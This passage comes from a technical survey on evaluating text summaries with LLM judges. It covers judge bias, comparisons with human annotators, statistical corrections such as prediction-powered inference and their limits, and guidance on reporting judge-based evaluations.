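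But the judges made errors that could distort a ranking. They overrated the summaries by about 5 points on average, and overrated some models much more than others. With GPT-4o as judge, summaries by GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet that people rated as equal would score 7 points apart. Averaging the three judges wouldn't fix this, because they all overrated GPT-4o by about 10 points. With only about 20 summaries per model, though, some of the variation may be due to chance.

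In a customer-support study at Airbnb, an LLM judge's answers were closer to an expert's than those of ordinary annotators. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, had GPT-4o and human annotators check summary notes for 522 cases. Both gave separate yes-or-no answers on whether the notes covered the customer's issue, recorded what the agent had promised, and were true to the conversation. An expert auditor supplied the correct answers, and the annotators' answer was the majority of three passes.

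| Question | GPT-4o: F1 | Annotators: F1 | GPT-4o: accuracy | Annotators: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's issue | 0.73 | 0.64 | 97.4% | 95.9% |
| Agent's promise | 0.47 | 0.33 | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Truthfulness | 0.53 | 0.39 | 93.5% | 92.9% |

Accuracy is high for both because most notes were fine, so F1 is more informative. The scores make sense only if F1 measures how well each side found the faulty notes, though the paper doesn't state this. The published figures suggest that only about 12 faults involved promises, and that GPT-4o found seven of them and the annotators four. That difference is too small to prove much. The judge's precision on truthfulness was 0.41, so the auditor accepted most of the notes the judge flagged.

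The study therefore shows that GPT-4o could replace these annotators, but doesn't show that it could replace the expert. GPT-4o was also about 15 times faster. When it later judged a comparison of summarizers, it didn't favor its own notes, giving them almost the same scores for completeness and truthfulness as the notes from Airbnb's best model.

### Which judgments are easier

Both successful judges were asked precise questions. In the BART experiment, GPT-4 had the vaguer task of deciding which of two decent summaries was better overall. But asking about a named quality doesn't make a question precise. When Zarei and colleagues replaced one overall choice with separate choices on four qualities, without asking for analysis or allowing ties, the verdicts became less consistent in seven of eight settings.

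Even with analysis and ties, the order of the summaries changed the verdict on informativeness in a median of 43% of comparisons, compared with 4% for fluency. To judge informativeness, a model has to decide which facts matter. If it is given a list of required facts, it only has to check whether the summary includes them. The result then depends on the quality of the list, as with the key facts in OmniCSEval.

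LLM judges also catch some kinds of error better than others. In the hotel study, Gemma 3 and o3-mini passed the attention checks that most crowd workers failed, such as a highlight promising views of New York's Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai, but both marked few of the subtler problems. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports a similar split for judges of AI research agents. Several leading models were generally better at detecting structural errors in how an agent used its tools than claims the evidence didn't support.

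Stronger judges usually agree more with human annotators. In *Summary of a Haystack*, GPT-3.5's correlation with human annotators was 0.50, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4o. Min and colleagues found that models that summarized well also tended to judge well, with a correlation of 0.71, although they tested only four judges. No judge was best on every criterion. For English summaries, Qwen 2.5 72B agreed most with people on faithfulness, GPT-4o on completeness, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on conciseness.

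Using a stronger model as the judge helps less when the summaries are almost equally good. GPT-4 was stronger than GPT-3.5 and BART, yet it reversed half of its verdicts on their summaries. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest judge that Zarei and colleagues tested, had the highest rate of reversals in any forced-choice setting. Judges agree more about whole systems than about single summaries. The four judges in that study ranked the summarizers in broadly similar orders, but their agreement on individual pairs was only fair to moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.29 to 0.52).

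## How far a small human sample can correct silver summaries

A researcher who suspects that silver references favor some systems can measure the effect on a few documents that also have gold references, then adjust the scores on the rest. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes this method for any study with a few trusted measurements and many predictions. Survey statisticians had long used the same calculation, called the difference estimator.

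### Adding the average difference

The researcher scores a system against silver references on a large set of N documents. On a random sample of n other documents, the researcher scores each summary against both a silver reference and a gold one. Then

corrected score = average silver score on the N documents + average of (gold score − silver score) on the n documents

Here is an invented example with two systems:

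| System | Average silver score | Average gold − silver difference | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.08 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.55 | −0.01 | 0.54 |

System A scores higher than System B against the silver references, but these scores are too high by 0.08 for A and only 0.01 for B, perhaps because A is related to the model that wrote the references. After correcting for these errors, B scores higher.

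The corrected score is right on average even if the silver references are poor, though poor references make it less precise. This holds only if the documents with both silver and gold summaries are a random sample of the same kind of text as the larger set, and the researcher did not use them to develop the silver summaries. A researcher who refined the prompt on those documents needs gold summaries of different ones for the correction.

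*Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) compared the method by Angelopoulos and colleagues with an earlier way of correcting predictions. Their method kept error rates at the stated level, while the earlier one did so only under very strong assumptions.

The correction estimates the score a system would get if every document had a gold reference. It doesn't improve the metric, so if ROUGE ranks systems badly with gold references, the corrected scores will rank them badly too. Researchers can avoid this problem by using human ratings as the gold scores.

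### How many gold documents a comparison needs

The variance of the corrected score is

variance = variance of silver scores ÷ N + variance of (gold − silver) ÷ n

The first term is small when there are thousands of silver documents, so the precision depends mostly on n and on how much the differences vary from document to document. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. If N is very large, the sample needed for a given margin is therefore about

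n = (1.96 × standard deviation of the differences ÷ margin)²

Suppose the silver and gold scores in the example each have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.12. With 100 shared documents and 2,000 silver ones, each system's corrected score has a margin of error of about 0.024. If the errors for the two systems are independent, B's lead of 0.02 has a margin of error of 0.035, so the sample is too small to show which system is better.

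Reducing the margin to 0.02 would take about 350 shared documents. Even then, a study would detect a true gap of 0.02 only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 1,000 documents, which would cost $5,500 at the earlier estimate of $5.50 per human summary.

Comparing systems A and B document by document usually takes fewer documents, because a document that is hard for one system is often hard for the other.

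### What 100 gold documents are worth

Applying the full correction isn't always best. If gold and silver scores vary equally and their correlation is below 0.5, the correction adds more noise than it removes, and the gold scores alone are more precise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore added a weight, λ:

corrected score = average gold score on the n documents + λ × (average silver score on the N documents − average silver score on the n documents)

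A weight of 0 ignores the silver scores, and a weight of 1 gives the original correction. The best value is

λ = covariance of gold and silver scores ÷ ((1 + n/N) × variance of silver scores)

The weight also adjusts for scale, so ROUGE scores can supplement human ratings from 1 to 5. In the example above, the best weight, about 0.65, gives a margin of 0.022, compared with 0.024 for the full correction and 0.029 for the 100 gold scores alone.

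With the best weight and unlimited silver documents, n gold documents give as precise an estimate as n ÷ (1 − r²) gold documents would without silver ones. Here r is the correlation between the gold and silver scores of one system's summaries. The table shows the equivalent number for 100 gold documents at different correlations.

| Correlation (r) | With unlimited silver documents | With 1,000 silver documents |
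|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 129 |
| 0.7 | 196 | 180 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 379 |

The gain is small unless the correlation is high, and correlations for individual summaries are usually modest. *SEAHORSE* (2023), a multilingual collection of human-rated summaries, includes metrics trained on those ratings. The largest metric's correlation with the human answers was 0.45 to 0.59 on five of the six questions and 0.86 on the sixth. By the formula, 100 human ratings would be worth 125 to 153 on the five questions and 384 on the sixth.

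A high system-level correlation doesn't help here. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) found that ROUGE-L and human judgments agreed well on which question-answering systems were better, but had a correlation of only 0.31 on one system's individual answers.

They tested essentially the same weighted correction on those answers and on CNN/DailyMail summaries, and it reduced the number of human judgments needed by only 7% to 13%. A modern judge may reduce that number further, because they used metrics available in 2018 and people rated the summaries' language rather than their content.

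But even a perfect metric can't save much if the human ratings are noisy. Chaganty and colleagues express this with

value of one rating = (1 + γ) ÷ (1 − ρ² + γ)

where ρ is the metric's correlation with the average opinion of many raters, and γ is the variance among raters divided by the true variance among summaries. For overall quality, γ was 1.00, so a perfect metric would at most double the value of each rating. Raters who agree as weakly as the experts who compared BART with GPT-3.5 would leave even less to gain.

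When workers corrected each summary and the team measured how much they changed, γ fell to 0.36, which raises the maximum to 3.8. But this method cost about 40 cents per summary instead of 15, and the amount of correction measures something slightly different from a quality rating.

### Very small samples

The *PPI++* paper states that its weighted method always improves on using the gold scores alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this holds only for large samples, because the researcher has to estimate the weight from the same few gold scores. For normally distributed scores and unlimited silver data, the method helps only if the correlation between gold and silver scores is above 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of gold documents. The threshold is 0.24 for 20 gold documents and 0.10 for 100, so most usable silver scores would meet it.

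A more serious problem is that the margins of error tend to be too narrow when the same documents are used to set the weight and compute the score. The remedy is to split the gold sample in half, use each half to set the weight for the other, and average the two results. Splitting the sample raises the required correlation to 0.35 for 20 documents and 0.14 for 100.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The proof covers yes-or-no scores, such as whether a summary is faithful.

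Suppose 90 of a system's 100 summaries are faithful. The table compares three invented judges that each give the right answer for 90 of the 100.

| Judge | Unfaithful summaries rejected | Faithful summaries rejected | Score it gives the system | What 100 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 80% | 180 |
| Balanced | 5 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 90% | 125 |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 100% | 100 |

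The strict judge catches every unfaithful summary, but half of its rejections are wrong. Even this judge less than doubles the value of the human labels. The judge that accepts everything adds nothing, although it agrees with people 90% of the time. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't guarantee savings. It doesn't make the uncorrected scores safe to use either, because these judges score the same system anywhere from 80% to 100%.

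The limit depends on several assumptions:

- The true score of each output is either 0 or 1.
- The researcher chooses the outputs for human labeling at random.
- The corrected score is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.
- The judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

The last assumption fits newly released models, which may be better than any available judge. It fails when judging is much easier than the task. If a system's summaries are faithful 90% of the time and a judge assesses 95% of them correctly, the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, and the limit is a factor of four instead of two.

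Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on exam questions and chatbot answers. With yes-or-no scores, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

Choosing or grouping the sample more carefully may help a little. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) groups outputs by their automatic score and corrects each group separately. This improved estimates of how many SEAHORSE summaries were fully supported by their sources, though the gain was smaller than in the method's best case.

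The limit doesn't directly cover ROUGE scores or ratings from 1 to 5. Dorner and colleagues extended it to judges that give graded scores, such as a 70% probability that an answer is correct, but the true score must still be 0 or 1. A ROUGE score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the summaries are correct, so it doesn't provide a success rate to compare with the judge's accuracy.

The formula n ÷ (1 − r²) applies to graded scores. A correlation (r) above about 0.71 would more than double the effective size of the human sample, whichever model is better. Chaganty and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can do better in the worst case. In simulations with graded true scores, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that both the original and weighted corrections generally gave reliable margins of error. The original correction was the least precise of the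 methods with reliable margins.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers another correction for yes-or-no labels. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of good outputs it accepts) and specificity (the share of bad outputs it rejects), both estimated from human labels.

### Testing whether an LLM can replace annotators

Some researchers want to stop using human annotators once they have checked the LLM. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this decision. It needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

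1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, check whether the LLM or that annotator is closer to the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the LLM's share of wins and ties, plus an allowance called ε, is significantly higher than the annotator's.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a statistical adjustment for running several tests.
5. Accept the LLM if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

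The allowance reflects the lower cost of an LLM. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

Suppose the LLM is closer on 25 of 100 summaries, the annotator is closer on 25, and they tie on 50. Counting ties for both, each has a share of 75%. Before the adjustment for several tests, the LLM passes easily with an allowance of 0.2 but fails with 0.1, even though it did as well as the annotator. It would need about 140 summaries to pass with the smaller allowance. With an allowance of 0.2 and a large enough sample, an LLM could pass while doing somewhat worse than an expert.

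None of the six LLMs passed on SummEval's expert ratings when prompted without examples, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed when the prompt included four rated summaries. Results also varied by the quality being rated, with most models passing on coherence and relevance but failing on consistency and fluency. These models are now old, and SummEval's public ratings may have been in their training data.

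The test also has a version for free text, which could use a similarity metric to compare whether an LLM's summary or a human writer's is closer to the other writers' summaries. This would favor summaries that resemble the rest, and it wouldn't catch a false statement in similar wording. The writers would also all have to summarize the same dozens of documents, whereas the students in GUM-SAGE wrote only eight summaries each.

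An LLM is less likely to pass if the annotators disagree a lot, which may point to unclear guidelines or a subjective task. A newer alternative, *AltRA-Test* (2026), checks whether agreement within the group gets meaningfully worse when an LLM replaces some annotators. The paper recommends reporting human agreement beside the result, because matching annotators who barely agree proves little. It also warns that the test can't detect errors that the LLM and the annotators share.

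A judge that passes either test could still favor a particular system, because neither test compares the judge's errors across systems. Researchers who use the judge to rank systems should therefore also correct its scores.

### When the human sample is unsound

All of these methods treat the human sample as the standard. Random annotator errors widen the margins of error, but shared errors bias the corrected scores. If the gold references were website highlights, for example, the correction would pull the scores toward a standard that readers have rated poorly. If annotators saw the silver summaries first and copied their mistakes, the gold-minus-silver differences would be too small.

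Readers of a paper often can't tell whether its human sample was sound. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined how papers at major computational linguistics conferences from 2023 to 2025 reported human evaluations of longer generated texts. The researchers checked 284 papers by hand against 20 criteria, such as the number of annotators, their pay and how well they agreed. They used an LLM to help analyze more than 1,800 others.

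Only about half of the papers included the annotators' guidelines or justified the qualities they measured. Very few calculated in advance how many items they needed, or reported statistical confidence. The reviewers gave credit for any information at all on a criterion, so adequate reporting is probably rarer. Readers can't check an evaluation properly when such details are missing, though it may still have been sound.

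Human evaluation is also becoming less common. Mei and colleagues used LLMs to classify papers from the main ACL conference, and counted human evaluation in 66% of those on longer texts in 2023 and 44% in 2025.

### Reporting an LLM judge

In September 2026, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, published 45 questions for researchers who use LLM judges, with summarization as one of three example uses. The questions fall under five headings, or cards:

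- **Context:** what the summaries are for, who will use the evaluation, and what harm errors could do.
- **Evaluation criteria:** what the judge should measure, and what the criteria miss.
- **Prototyping:** which models and prompts the researchers tried, whether the test set included hard cases, and whether the criteria changed along the way.
- **Pipeline:** the model's version and access date, the prompt, the cost, and how the researchers calculated the final score.
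- **Evaluation:** how the researchers checked the judge, and what its limitations are.

The prototyping questions are especially useful because a researcher who tries many prompts and reports only the best one makes the judge look more reliable than it is. Chehbouni and colleagues also stress that agreement with a reference score is only part of showing that a judge measures what it should.

The cards set no minimum standard, so a researcher could answer all 45 questions and still have a poor judge. No question directly covers whether the judge is related to the systems it scores or to the model that wrote the references. A study that corrects silver scores should add this information, along with the number of gold documents, how the researchers chose them, the correlation between gold and silver scores, and the margin of error for each comparison.
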